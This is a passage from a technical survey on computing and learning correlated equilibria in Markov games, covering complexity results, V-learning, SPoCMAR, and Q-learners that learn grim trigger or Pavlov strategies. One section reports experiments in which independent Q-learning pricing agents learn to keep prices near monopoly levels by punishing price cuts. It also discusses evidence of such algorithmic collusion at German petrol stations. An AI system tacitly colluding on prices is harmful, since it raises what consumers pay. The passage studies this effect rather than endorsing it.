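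Gan and Majumdar prove that finding the best stationary equilibrium is NP-hard even with both kinds of error allowed. Strategies with memory can therefore be better for the players and easier to compute, since the mediator can choose its promises separately after each history.

### When two players take turns

Turn-taking games allow more accurate methods. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) studies two-player games with a known last step and a mediator who reveals each recommendation only when the player has to act. Its method punishes every deviation as harshly as possible, which does not lower the players' payoffs as long as everyone obeys.

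Fixing the punishment simplifies the incentive constraint. When only one player acts in a state, that player's best deviation is the same whatever the mediator recommended, whereas with simultaneous moves it depends on what the recommendation reveals about the other player's action. Each state therefore has a single number, the payoff that the acting player could get by deviating and being punished. A plan satisfies the constraint if the acting player can always expect at least this much from following it. In the Breakup Game, these numbers are 1 on player 1's turn and −1 on player 2's.

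The best plan then solves a decision process in which the acting player must get a minimum payoff in each state. For every state and action, Zhang and colleagues consider the frontier of the value set, a curve showing the most one player can get for each payoff to the other. To find the best point on it for given weights on the two players' payoffs, the algorithm first finds the best points in the later states, averages them and adds the current rewards. If the result gives the acting player less than its minimum, the algorithm replaces it with the point on the curve where that player gets exactly the minimum. In the Breakup Game, (1, −0.5) is such a point, because player 1 gets exactly 1, the payoff it could have had by exiting.

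A frontier can have exponentially many corners, so the algorithm computes only the points it needs instead of storing the whole frontier. It finds the point where the minimum applies by running a binary search over weights until it has the neighbouring corner on each side, and then mixing the two.

How exact the answer is depends on whether one or both players need incentives to obey. In the Stackelberg version, player 1 commits to its strategy in advance, so only player 2 needs them. The corners are then far enough apart for the search to find them exactly, and the algorithm takes polynomial time. If both players need incentives, two corners can be too close together for the search to separate. Zhang and colleagues then get within ε of the best equilibrium in time polynomial in log(1/ε). An extra decimal place of precision adds little computation, whereas in Gan and Majumdar's method for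 two players it can multiply the number of grid points by a thousand.

Gan and Majumdar also have a faster algorithm for turn-taking games with many players and no last step. A player who will not act for a long time cares little about small changes now, and the same discounting lets the algorithm ignore anyone who has not acted recently. Its running time is polynomial in the number of players, but it must track the states visited during that recent period, which is about 64 steps when γ = 0.9 and the grid spacing is 0.005. A game with only ten states would then have more than 10⁶⁴ combinations to consider, so the result is so far of theoretical interest.

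### Three or more players

Littman and Stone's result for repeated games does not extend beyond two players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in a repeated game with three players, as it is in a one-shot game with two players. This holds even if every reward is −1, 0 or 1.

One difficulty is computing the punishment. When two players punish a third, they must randomise independently, and Borgs and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to compute how low they can force the third player's payoff. Their proof uses another NP-hard problem, colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no linked nodes match.

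In the game they construct, each punisher names a node and a colour. The third player picks one punisher and guesses its node, getting 1 if the guess is right or if the punishers' answers contradict a proper colouring, and 0 otherwise. If the network has n nodes and a proper colouring exists, each punisher can pick a node at random and give its correct colour, which holds the third player to 1/n. If no proper colouring exists, the punishers sometimes contradict each other and the third player can always get more than 1/n. Computing the harshest punishment would therefore reveal whether the network has a proper colouring.

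Borgs and colleagues use a second construction to show that the players can't avoid this difficulty by choosing a milder punishment that is easier to find. They take any one-shot game and add a "kibitzer", an onlooker who names one of the players and suggests a different action for it. If the suggestion would have earned the player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. These payments replace the original rewards.

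Each original player can guarantee itself at least 0 by choosing a best reply to the others, and the kibitzer can guarantee 0 by copying a player's strategy. Since the payments add up to zero, everyone gets exactly 0 in equilibrium, so there are no gains from cooperation that threats could enforce. The kibitzer gets 0 only if its suggestions never help, so the other players must be in a Nash equilibrium of the original game in every round. An efficient algorithm for finding equilibria of three-player repeated games could therefore also find Nash equilibria of two-player one-shot games efficiently.

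In *The truth behind the myth of the Folk theorem*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2019) reply that the conclusion depends on how one models the players. They assume that players have limited computing power but can keep information between rounds and use public-key cryptography. An approximate equilibrium can then be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

A shared secret signal also removes the difficulty in the colouring game. The two punishers can use the signal to pick one node at random, and both name that node and the colour red. They never contradict each other, and the third player guesses the node with probability 1/n, whether or not the network has a proper colouring. Mac Dermed and Isbell rely on this kind of coordination when they treat all the punishers as a single opponent, which makes computing a threat a two-player zero-sum game again. Gan and Majumdar's mediator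 can also correlate punishments, so the hardness result does not apply to their method. They leave open whether a single correlated equilibrium, not necessarily the best, can be found in time polynomial in the number of players.

### What the players must know and share

All of these methods for Markov games require complete knowledge of the transition probabilities and every player's rewards. The players must also be able to detect deviations, which the algorithms ensure by making past actions visible to everyone. The methods differ in how the players coordinate.

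| Method | Random signal or mediator | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| FolkEgal | None; the players alternate between plans on a schedule | Agreement on the plan before play |
| Murray and Gordon | A public random signal | Free discussion and bargaining |
| Mac Dermed and Isbell; MacDermed and colleagues | A shared random signal | Free discussion |
| Gan and Majumdar | A mediator who recommends actions privately at each step | Only with the mediator |
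| Zhang and colleagues | A mediator who recommends an action when a player has to act | Only with the mediator |

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than they look. Murray and Gordon point out that cryptographic protocols can replace a public random signal, so the players do not need to trust an outsider to supply one. In Gan and Majumdar's method, the mediator stores the value sets and the current target and solves a linear program at each step to find the next recommendation, so it never has to write out its whole policy.

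Knowing the other players' rewards is a harder requirement. In the Breakup Game, player 1's threat works because player 2 loses twice as much when player 1 exits as when player 2 does. If player 2 lost only 1 whoever exited, retaliation one step later would be worth −0.9 to it, so it would rather pass and be punished than exit at once for −1. A plan that relies on this threat could then not reach the corner at (1, −0.5), and a player who had misjudged the other's rewards would find out only when the threat failed.

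## What recent learning guarantees cover

The methods in the previous section require complete knowledge of the game. Since 2021, learning theorists have shown that players who know neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities can also find equilibria of general-sum Markov games, and have bounded how much play this takes. Most of their results concern episodic games, which start in a fixed state, last H steps and then restart. The players look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε per episode by deviating.

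Nash-Q and Correlated-Q store a Q-value for every joint action. With ten players and ten actions each, a single player's table would need ten billion entries per state. Researchers call this exponential growth with the number of players the "curse of multiagents".

### V-learning

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the curse by not storing Q-values. Each player runs the algorithm independently and stores, for every state and step, an estimate of the state's value, a visit count and a probability for each of the player's own actions. A player with ten actions therefore stores twelve numbers per state and step, however many others are playing.

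Suppose a player is in state s at step h. It draws an action from its current probabilities, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and sees the next state s′. It then updates its value estimate:

V_h(s) ← (1 − α) V_h(s) + α [r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β].

The update doesn't require taking a maximum or solving a stage game. The bonus β encourages exploration by keeping the estimates optimistic, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. On the t-th visit, α is (H + 1)/(H + t). The player also caps the estimate at H + 1 − h, the most it could earn in the remaining steps.

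A no-regret learner at that state and step adjusts the action probabilities using the action taken and a "loss" of (H − r − V_{h+1}(s′))/H, which is small when the action led to high rewards. For example, on the hundredth visit to a state at step 4 of a ten-step game, α is 0.1. If the old estimate is 5, the reward 0.5, the next state's value 5.5 and the bonus 0.2, the estimate rises to 5.12 and the loss is 0.4.

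Independent Q-learning has no general guarantee because the other players keep changing their behaviour. V-learning can tolerate this because it uses no-regret learners, which do almost as well as their best fixed action against any sequence of losses, including losses that depend on adaptive opponents. When every player uses such learners, a suitable average of their play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. To reach a correlated equilibrium, the players need learners with the stronger property that replacing every use of one action with another would not have helped in hindsight.

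Suppose S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions any player has. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, V-learning needs H⁵SA/ε² episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium and H⁵SA²/ε² to find a correlated one. Every algorithm needs at least about H³SA/ε². The best earlier method for general-sum games needed a central controller and H⁴S²/ε² episodes multiplied by the number of joint actions. With ten players and H, S and A all equal to 10, V-learning's formula for the coarse equilibrium gives a number a billion times smaller than the earlier method's formula.

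### An output that depends on the past but does not punish

The players' final action probabilities need not form an equilibrium, so V-learning outputs a mixture of the strategies they used during training. To play this mixture, the players use a shared random seed to pick a training episode, say number 700. They then use the seed to choose one of their 699 earlier visits to the starting state, with more weight on recent visits. If they choose episode 650, they play the first step as they did in that episode. At the second step, they choose one of the visits to the current state before episode 650, and they continue in the same way.

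The output is history-dependent because each choice limits the next one. If the players had reached a different state at step 2, they would have consulted a different list, perhaps landed on a different episode, and so played step 3 differently. Jin and colleagues state that the strategies depend on the seed and the past states. Past actions affect the strategies only through the states they led to.

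The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so the output cannot depend on whether a player has defected. A player who ignored the output and always defected would gain exactly 1 for every round in which it would otherwise have cooperated. If the players have found an equilibrium to within ε, each of them therefore cooperates in at most ε rounds per episode on average, and this limit falls as learning brings ε closer to zero.

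In the keep-or-send game, the state does reveal what a player did, so the output may change after player 2 sends the game back. But each no-regret learner adjusts its probabilities only to raise its own player's reward from that step on, so any harm to player 2 is a side effect. The guarantee also covers only the total expected reward from the start of an episode, so it puts little constraint on how the players would behave after a deviation that rarely occurred in training.

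The shared seed raises another problem, because a player who has received it can work out its whole plan in advance. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Player 1 can take 1.25 and stop, or enter a game of "Bach or Stravinsky", where the players get (2, 1) if both choose Bach, (1, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they differ. If a referee tosses a coin to choose between the two matching outcomes, entering is worth 1.5 to player 1 on average, so player 1 should enter. But if player 1 knows beforehand that the coin has selected Stravinsky, it expects only 1 and prefers to stop.

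One remedy is to work backwards from the last step using correlated equilibria in which a player expects the same payoff whatever the referee recommends. For a fixed number of players, this takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. However, it is a planning method and requires the game to be known.

### Strategies that depend only on the state and step

V-learning's output takes a lot of memory because each player must store its strategies from every episode. Daskalakis and colleagues designed an algorithm, SPoCMAR, whose output depends only on the current state and the step number. It trains backward from the last step. Once the players have an average strategy and a value for each state at step h + 1, they hold those values fixed and run no-regret learners at step h.

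The difficulty is reaching the states needed for training. SPoCMAR keeps a collection of strategies known to reach particular states, and assigns the highest possible value to every state it has not yet reached so that the players try to reach it. It stops when its latest strategies reach no new states with appreciable probability. States that the players cannot reach remain unexplored, so the resulting strategies form an equilibrium from the start of the game but need not form one from every state.

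SPoCMAR needs about H¹⁰S³A/ε³ episodes. According to *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024), later work reduced this to H⁶S²A/ε². *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games in which a player's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total traffic on a road. The adapted algorithm's bound grows with the length of the game, the number of states and the number of actions at the same rate as V-learning's.

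### How fast the error falls

Another line of work studies how quickly the error falls when players have much better information. In *Õ(T^{-1}) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games*, Mao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume an oracle that tells each player what each of its actions would have earned on average. The players use "optimistic" learners, which treat the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. These forecasts are accurate when the other players are also changing strategy slowly.

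*Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) independently reached about the same rate for correlated equilibria. For coarse correlated equilibria, the error in the 2024 result fell as (log T)⁵/T after T rounds of learning. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, improved this to (log T)/T by adjusting the learning rate during play.

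| Result | Error after T rounds, ignoring logarithms | Extra rounds needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated equilibrium, best rate before 2024 | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, best rate before 2024 | 1/T^(3/4) | 22 times |
| Both kinds, 2024 and 2025 | 1/T | 10 times |
| Both kinds, seeing only the rewards of actions taken | 1/√T | 100 times |

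The first three rows require the oracle, so they describe a way to compute an equilibrium more than learning by trial and error.

These algorithms also need the players to share a random seed when they play the learned policy, and V-learning does not guarantee that players do well while they are still learning. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies players who share nothing, not even random numbers, and whose play during training must average out to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In its algorithm, players learn slowly at early steps of the game and quickly at late ones, so that the mix of histories reaching the late steps changes gradually.

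When players observe the exact value of each of their actions after every episode, the error falls only as 1/T^(3/(3H+1)). With H = 10, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 20 billion times as many episodes. Discounting makes the late steps less important and improves the bound to a quasi-polynomial one, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that independent learners cannot reach high accuracy in polynomial time if "ETH for PPAD" holds. This is the assumption that a certain search problem takes nearly exponential time. It is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the satisfiability of logical formulas. In October 2026, OpenAI said its models had generated a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer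 science and physics*. ETH for PPAD is a separate assumption and remains unproved.

### Why stationary equilibria are harder

None of these algorithms outputs a stationary equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues helped explain why by proving that computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and therefore at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. The result holds with two players who take turns, γ = 1/2 and a fixed permitted error.

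In a one-shot game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to find with a linear program. Turn-based games lose this advantage because only one player's action matters in each state. There is nothing to correlate, so every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that in a stationary equilibrium, one player's incentives can determine another's probabilities. In the keep-or-send game, adding x to two of player 1's rewards changed the probability that player 2 sends to 5/12 + x/3, so the equilibrium in effect computes a function of x. Daskalakis and colleagues build small groups of states whose equilibrium probabilities approximate the operations of a circuit, and connect them so that one group's output is another's input. Finding an equilibrium then means finding consistent values for the whole circuit, a problem already known to be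 PPAD-hard.

This argument covers equilibria that hold from every state. For equilibria that only have to hold on average over the starting states, the hardness result for a fixed error depended on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which says that it is hard to satisfy even most parts of such a circuit. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that several versions of the conjecture are equivalent. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture. If the proof is correct, the weaker kind of equilibrium is hard to find too.

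Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that the problem remains hard even when a single player controls every transition and both affect the rewards, so the hardness does not depend on players taking turns to control the game. In the same games, however, no-regret learning efficiently finds an equilibrium if the players can draw one shared random seed at the start and use it to select stationary strategies for the whole game. In the hard version, they cannot remember the seed from one step to the next. Remembering it is enough to make the problem easy here, even though the seed contains no information about how anyone has played.

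Finding a good equilibrium is a separate problem. Gan and Majumdar show that finding the best stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players, at most four actions each and games of three steps. The result extends to time-dependent strategies, because the players in the constructed games can reach each state at only one step, so knowing the step adds no information beyond the state. Value-set iteration avoids this hardness by using history-dependent strategies.

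| Strategies | Compute a coarse correlated equilibrium | Learn one by playing | Compute the best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard | NP-hard |
| Time-dependent | Polynomial, by working backwards | Polynomial, with SPoCMAR | NP-hard |
| History-dependent | Polynomial | Polynomial, with V-learning | Polynomial for a fixed number of players and discount factor |

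All entries refer to approximate equilibria. The learning column does not indicate how good these equilibria are, and its algorithms may reach one that is bad for every player.

### Unravelling from the last step

V-learning and SPoCMAR both assign zero value to everything after step H. To apply SPoCMAR to a discounted game that never ends, Daskalakis and colleagues cut the game off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, which is about 46 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. An equilibrium of the shortened game is nearly an equilibrium of the original. But an equilibrium of the original may not be an equilibrium of the shortened game, and cooperative equilibria may be among those lost.

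In Gan and Majumdar's example, the game ends as soon as anyone defects. If we replace the paper's payoffs with those of the running dilemma and set γ = 2/3, permanent cooperation yields 9 and defecting against a cooperator yields 4. With these payoffs and no fixed end, cooperation is an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/4.

If the game stops after 30 steps, cooperation unravels from the last step, as an earlier section explained, because cooperating one step before the end earns only 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 3.67. This happens even though everything after step 30 is worth less than 0.0001 at the start. The equilibrium value at the start is 1 whether the game lasts 30 steps or 30 million steps.

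Whether cooperation unravels depends on the players' payoff at the last step. If mutual defection gave each player 2 instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma and the players would still defect at the last step. But cooperating one step earlier would be worth 3 + 2/3 × 2 = 4.33, more than the 4 from defecting.

| Steps left | Best equilibrium value if mutual defection pays 1 | Best equilibrium value if mutual defection pays 2 |
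|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.89 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.93 |
| 10 | 1 | 8.82 |

With the original payoffs, cooperation would also survive if the players valued the game after the cut at 1.5 or more, since 3 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 4. That threshold is far below the true value of 9, and below the 2.4 that players would get by choosing actions at random. Gan and Majumdar recommend adding such an estimate to a shortened game, and the optimistic starting sets in value-set iteration provide one.

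Unravelling also depends on how one measures the error. At the start of the 30-step game, a gain of 1 in the last step is worth (2/3)²⁹, or about 0.000008. Cooperating throughout is therefore an approximate equilibrium by the standard of Daskalakis and colleagues, who count gains from the start of the game. Gan and Majumdar require the possible gain to be small after every history, which rules out cooperating throughout. A learning guarantee that measures gains from the start allows both cooperation and permanent defection.

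### Last stages with several equilibria

A last stage with more than one equilibrium can support a threat, because the players can choose between the equilibria based on earlier behaviour. Suppose they play the running dilemma for a fixed number of rounds and then Bach or Stravinsky once, with its payoffs doubled to (4, 2) and (2, 4). If nobody has defected, they toss a coin to choose between the two matching outcomes, and each expects 3. If anyone has defected, they play the equilibrium in which both randomise, and each expects only 4/3.

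Defecting in the last round of the dilemma gains 1 and loses 5/3 one step later. Discounted at γ = 2/3, the loss is worth 1.11, which is enough to deter defection. In earlier rounds, the players can also respond to a defection by defecting until the last stage, which makes the punishment larger. Each response is an equilibrium from that point on, so the threats are credible even though the game has a fixed end.

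With the original payoffs, a defector would lose only 5/6 in the last stage, which is less than the gain from defecting even for perfectly patient players. To deter defection, the players would have to play Bach or Stravinsky twice at the end, and γ would have to be at least about 0.70.

The Bach or Stravinsky state is the same whether or not a player defected in the prisoner's dilemma. SPoCMAR therefore has to assign it a single value per player, and V-learning's output cannot depend on the defection either. To use the threat, the players need strategies that depend on past actions.

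## Q-learners that remember past actions

A Q-learner remembers the last round if its state includes the last joint action. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this replaces the single state with four: CC, CD, DC and DD, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the player's own action comes first. The Q-table grows from two entries to eight, and Watkins's update rule stays the same. A player with this table could learn to make a threat, but whether it does depends largely on its initial Q-values and how it explores.

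### The three fixed points

Suppose two players follow the same strategy, and their Q-tables are correct for an opponent who follows it. If the best action in each state is the one the strategy prescribes, further updates change nothing, and the strategy is a fixed point of Q-learning. Usui and Ueda showed in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) that only always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are such fixed points for players who remember one round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues build on this result in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) and point out that all three are also subgame-perfect equilibria.

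With a memory this short, grim trigger becomes "cooperate after mutual cooperation, otherwise defect". The table gives the Q-values at each fixed point for the running example's payoffs and γ = 0.9, listing the value of cooperating before the value of defecting.

| Last round | Always defect | Grim trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 9, 10 | 30, 13 | 30, 29.2 |
| CD or DC | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 25.2, 28 |
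| DD | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 30, 29.2 |

Pavlov's one-round punishment outweighs the gain from cheating only if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2. Even at γ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth only 0.8 more than defecting. Grim trigger needs γ > 1/3, and always defecting is a fixed point for every γ.

Tit-for-tat is missing because a player facing it has no reason to copy it. A tit-for-tat opponent's next move depends only on the player's last action. In both CC and CD the player has just cooperated, so the opponent will cooperate next, and each action has the same value in CC as in CD. But tit-for-tat cooperates in CC and defects in CD, so one of these choices must be suboptimal unless the two actions have equal value.

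Exploration makes Pavlov harder to sustain, because accidental defections interrupt cooperation. If each player takes the lower-valued action with probability ε, the condition for the running payoffs becomes γ(1 − 2ε)(2 − 6ε) > 1. With γ = 0.9, ε must be below about 0.10. If ε is 0.12 or more, Pavlov is not a fixed point for any γ.

### From permanent defection to Pavlov

Bertrand and colleagues prove that players who start by defecting can reach Pavlov if some of their Q-values start high enough, even though always defect is a fixed point. The proof assumes self-play, meaning here that both players choose their actions from a single Q-table.

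The argument is easiest to follow without exploration. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.1, both players have just defected, and the table starts with these values:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 25 | 28 |
| DD | 15 | 18 |

Defecting also has the higher value after CD and DC, so the players begin with always defect. Learning then goes through three phases:

1. In rounds 1 to 47, both players defect and get 1 per round. The entry for defecting after DD falls from 18 towards its true value of 10, until it drops below the 15 for cooperating.
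2. In round 48, both players cooperate. Defecting still has the higher value after CC, so they defect in round 49, and they continue to alternate. Bertrand and colleagues call this strategy "lose-shift": cooperate after mutual defection and defect after anything else. Rewards that alternate between 3 and 1 do not justify an estimate of 28 for defecting after CC, and by the end of round 53 it has fallen to 24.9.
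3. Cooperating after CC now has the higher value, 25. The players have arrived at Pavlov and cooperate from round 54 onwards, while the entry for cooperating after CC rises towards its true value of 30.

Lose-shift is not a fixed point, because after DD a player who defected while the other cooperated would get 4 instead of 3 and face the same future. Players who share a Q-table and never explore cannot learn this, since they always choose the same action as each other.

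The proof requires the initial Q-value for cooperating after DD to be between 10, the value of permanent defection, and 19.5, the value of alternating forever from a round of mutual defection. The initial Q-value for cooperating after CC must be between 19.5 and 30, and above the Q-value for defecting after DD. These initial values are optimistic for players who are currently defecting. If the Q-value for cooperating after DD started at 9, its correct value against a permanent defector, the players would defect forever.

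Letting the players act at random first can produce optimistic values. With the payoffs of the running example, defecting is then worth 25 in every state and cooperating 24, far more than either is worth once both players defect. This start meets the conditions only approximately. Bertrand and colleagues used it for a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, and the network learned Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

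The proof depends even more on self-play than on optimism. Because the players share a table, they begin to cooperate in the same round. With separate tables, one player might try cooperating while the other still defected, receive a payoff of 0, and lower its estimate of the value of cooperating. Without exploration, players who share a table also never reach CD or DC, so they never learn to punish. Their rule of defecting after a mismatch comes from their initial strategy.

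Bertrand and colleagues also prove a version with exploration, in which players sometimes mismatch. If the learning rate α and ε are small enough, the players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, in time proportional to 1/α. Lose-shift counts as cooperative in this theorem, although two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round. In the simulations, γ was 0.6 and the gain from cheating was an eighth of the loss from a round of punishment, compared with half in the running dilemma. Even with this weak temptation, players did not cooperate when ε was 0.2.

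Bertrand and colleagues describe self-play as the main limitation of their analysis. They cite 2023 simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which learners with separate tables kept switching between strategies but played Pavlov most of the time.

### Starting close to an equilibrium

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues don't use the shared table. They prove that patient, independent Q-learners can sustain nearly any payoffs that give each player more than the level the others can hold it to without randomising. In the running dilemma, this means more than 1 per round. The rewards the players collect while learning are also likely to be close to these payoffs.

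The theorem is local, because it applies only to players whose Q-tables start near those of a suitable equilibrium, in which every deviation causes a strict loss. Because the losses are strict, small errors in the Q-values do not change which action a player chooses. In the Pavlov table above, the Q-values of the two actions differ by at least 0.8, so errors below 0.4 in every entry do not change any choice. The same is true of permanent defection, where the difference is 1 and errors below 0.5 are harmless. Learners who start close to either cooperation or permanent defection are therefore likely to stay there.

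Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, measured the effect of starting values in a simpler setting. In a harmony game, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. The rewards were 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone. When players remember one round, this game also has three symmetric fixed points: always cooperate, Pavlov and lose-shift, which Komatsu calls "frequent handshake". Two learners with separate Q-tables played 1,000 trials from each set of starting values. The table shows how often both learned the same strategy.

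| Starting Q-values | Initial exploration rate | Always cooperate | Pavlov | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Favouring Pavlov | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Favouring lose-shift | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All zero | 0.02 | 823 | 64 | 13 |
| Favouring Pavlov | 0.02 | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| Favouring lose-shift | 0.02 | 0 | 7 | 993 |

With little exploration, the learners nearly always kept the strategy they started with, even when it was lose-shift, which wastes half the rounds. Heavy early exploration erased the starting values. Komatsu suggests that because a random opponent does not react to the past, the learner picks the best action for a single round, which is to cooperate in the harmony game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. This agrees with Bertrand and colleagues' observation that always defect is the only fixed point when players act completely at random.

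The learning rate and the discount factor also affect cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of two Q-learners in a dilemma where a player gains 0.2 by cheating and loses 1 under mutual defection. The players cooperated most when they changed their estimates slowly and valued the future highly, and they sustained this cooperation by playing Pavlov. Short-sighted players who learned slowly still cooperated at a moderate level, which a threat of future punishment cannot easily explain. The review also reports that Su and colleagues used multi-agent reinforcement learning to discover "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", a strategy with a two-round memory that did better than most known strategies in pairwise play.

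### Pricing algorithms

Firms that set prices face the same kind of dilemma. Each can gain customers by undercutting the others, but all earn more if prices stay high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would learn to keep prices high without instructions to do so or a way to communicate.

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products and set prices simultaneously in each period. Each firm has its own Q-learner, which chooses from 15 prices, from slightly below the one-shot equilibrium price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each Q-table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. The learners begin by choosing prices at random and gradually explore less. A session ends once neither learner's strategy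 has changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded, running 1,000 sessions for each combination. On a scale where 0 is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and 100 per cent is the profit of a monopoly, average profits were between 70 and 90 per cent for every combination. Prices also stayed well above the competitive level with three or four firms, though less so than with two.

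They forced one of the trained learners to cut its price to learn why firms did not undercut each other. The rival punished the cut with lower prices for a limited time, and then both firms gradually returned to their earlier prices. A memory of one period can support a punishment that lasts several periods because different pairs of prices can mark its successive stages. Barlo and colleagues identified this advantage of having many actions in their work on one-round memory.

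Two further tests support the view that threats kept prices high. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. They attribute a slight rise at even lower discount factors to a side effect on the speed of learning. In the second test, learners without memory gained little more than the 12 per cent that rounding prices up to the nearest permitted level could produce.

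They also calculated each learner's best reply to its rival's final strategy. With the parameters they studied most closely, both learners played best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2 per cent. These figures cover only the prices that occur in normal play. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires best replies to every possible pair of past prices, and the learners very rarely met that requirement.

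Learning was slow. With intermediate parameters, a session took 850,000 periods on average, or about 590 days if firms changed prices every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, but they treat the time scale as an open issue.

### High prices without threats

High prices alone do not show that players have learned to punish. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak reported that Q-learners competing on quantity produced less than in the one-shot equilibrium, which raises prices. The reduction was larger when the learners had no memory and did not care about the future. Such learners cannot deter cheating, so Calvano and colleagues suspect the learners had failed to find their best strategy.

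Insufficient exploration can cause this failure. Suppose two players without memory cooperate in the running dilemma, and each player's two Q-values are near 30. A player that occasionally tries defecting gets 4 + 27 = 31, so its Q-value for defecting slowly rises. Once defecting has the higher Q-value for both players, both defect and get 1 + 27 = 28, so that Q-value quickly falls and they return to cooperating. They rarely defect against a cooperator, so they never properly learn that defecting earns more whatever the other does. Bertrand and colleagues describe a 2022 analysis by Banchio and Mantegazza that finds such a state of partial cooperation, in which the two Q-values are equal, for some rewards and exploration rates. This state is not an equilibrium of the game, because no threat deters a player from defecting all the time.

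The experiment by Calvano and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because removing memory eliminated most of the extra profit. But although punishment clearly occurred, it may not account for all of the increase in prices. Profits were high even when exploration faded so quickly that the learners often failed to reach an equilibrium, and the correlation between profits and equilibrium play was only 0.12.

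Evidence from real markets is consistent with either explanation. In a 2024 study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software based on machine learning spread after 2017, Assad and colleagues found that adopting the software increased profit margins only if several competitors also used it. Bertrand and colleagues regard this as consistent with collusion between algorithms. The pattern suggests that interaction between the programs matters, but it does not show whether they punish price cuts. Firms usually keep the details of their pricing software secret, so researchers cannot test how it responds to a forced price cut, as they can in a simulation.

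### A learned version of tit-for-tat

In larger Markov games, it may not be obvious what counts as a defection, because a player cooperates or defects through a long series of moves and many different moves may be harmless. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed a version of tit-for-tat for such games. Before play, their player learns a cooperative policy, by training with both players maximising the sum of their rewards, and a punishing policy, by training with each maximising its own reward. It then switches between the two policies during play.

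During play, the player starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with the one that policy prescribes. It estimates how much the partner gained from the difference, assuming that both cooperate afterwards. This estimate is the partner's "debit" for the step:

debit = Q_partner(s, action taken) − Q_partner(s, cooperative action).

The player adds up the debits and, when the total passes a threshold, switches to the punishing policy for k steps before returning to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than the total debit multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1. A higher threshold prevents punishment for small estimation errors, but it also leaves more defection unpunished.

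In the keep-or-send game, where γ is 3/4, the cooperative policy is for player 1 to send and player 2 to keep. If player 2 sends the game back once, player 2's value rises from 4 to 4.5, so its debit is 0.5. If player 1 then keeps for one step before sending again, player 2's value in state 1 falls from 6 to 4.5, a loss of 1.5. With a safety factor of 2, one step of punishment is enough.

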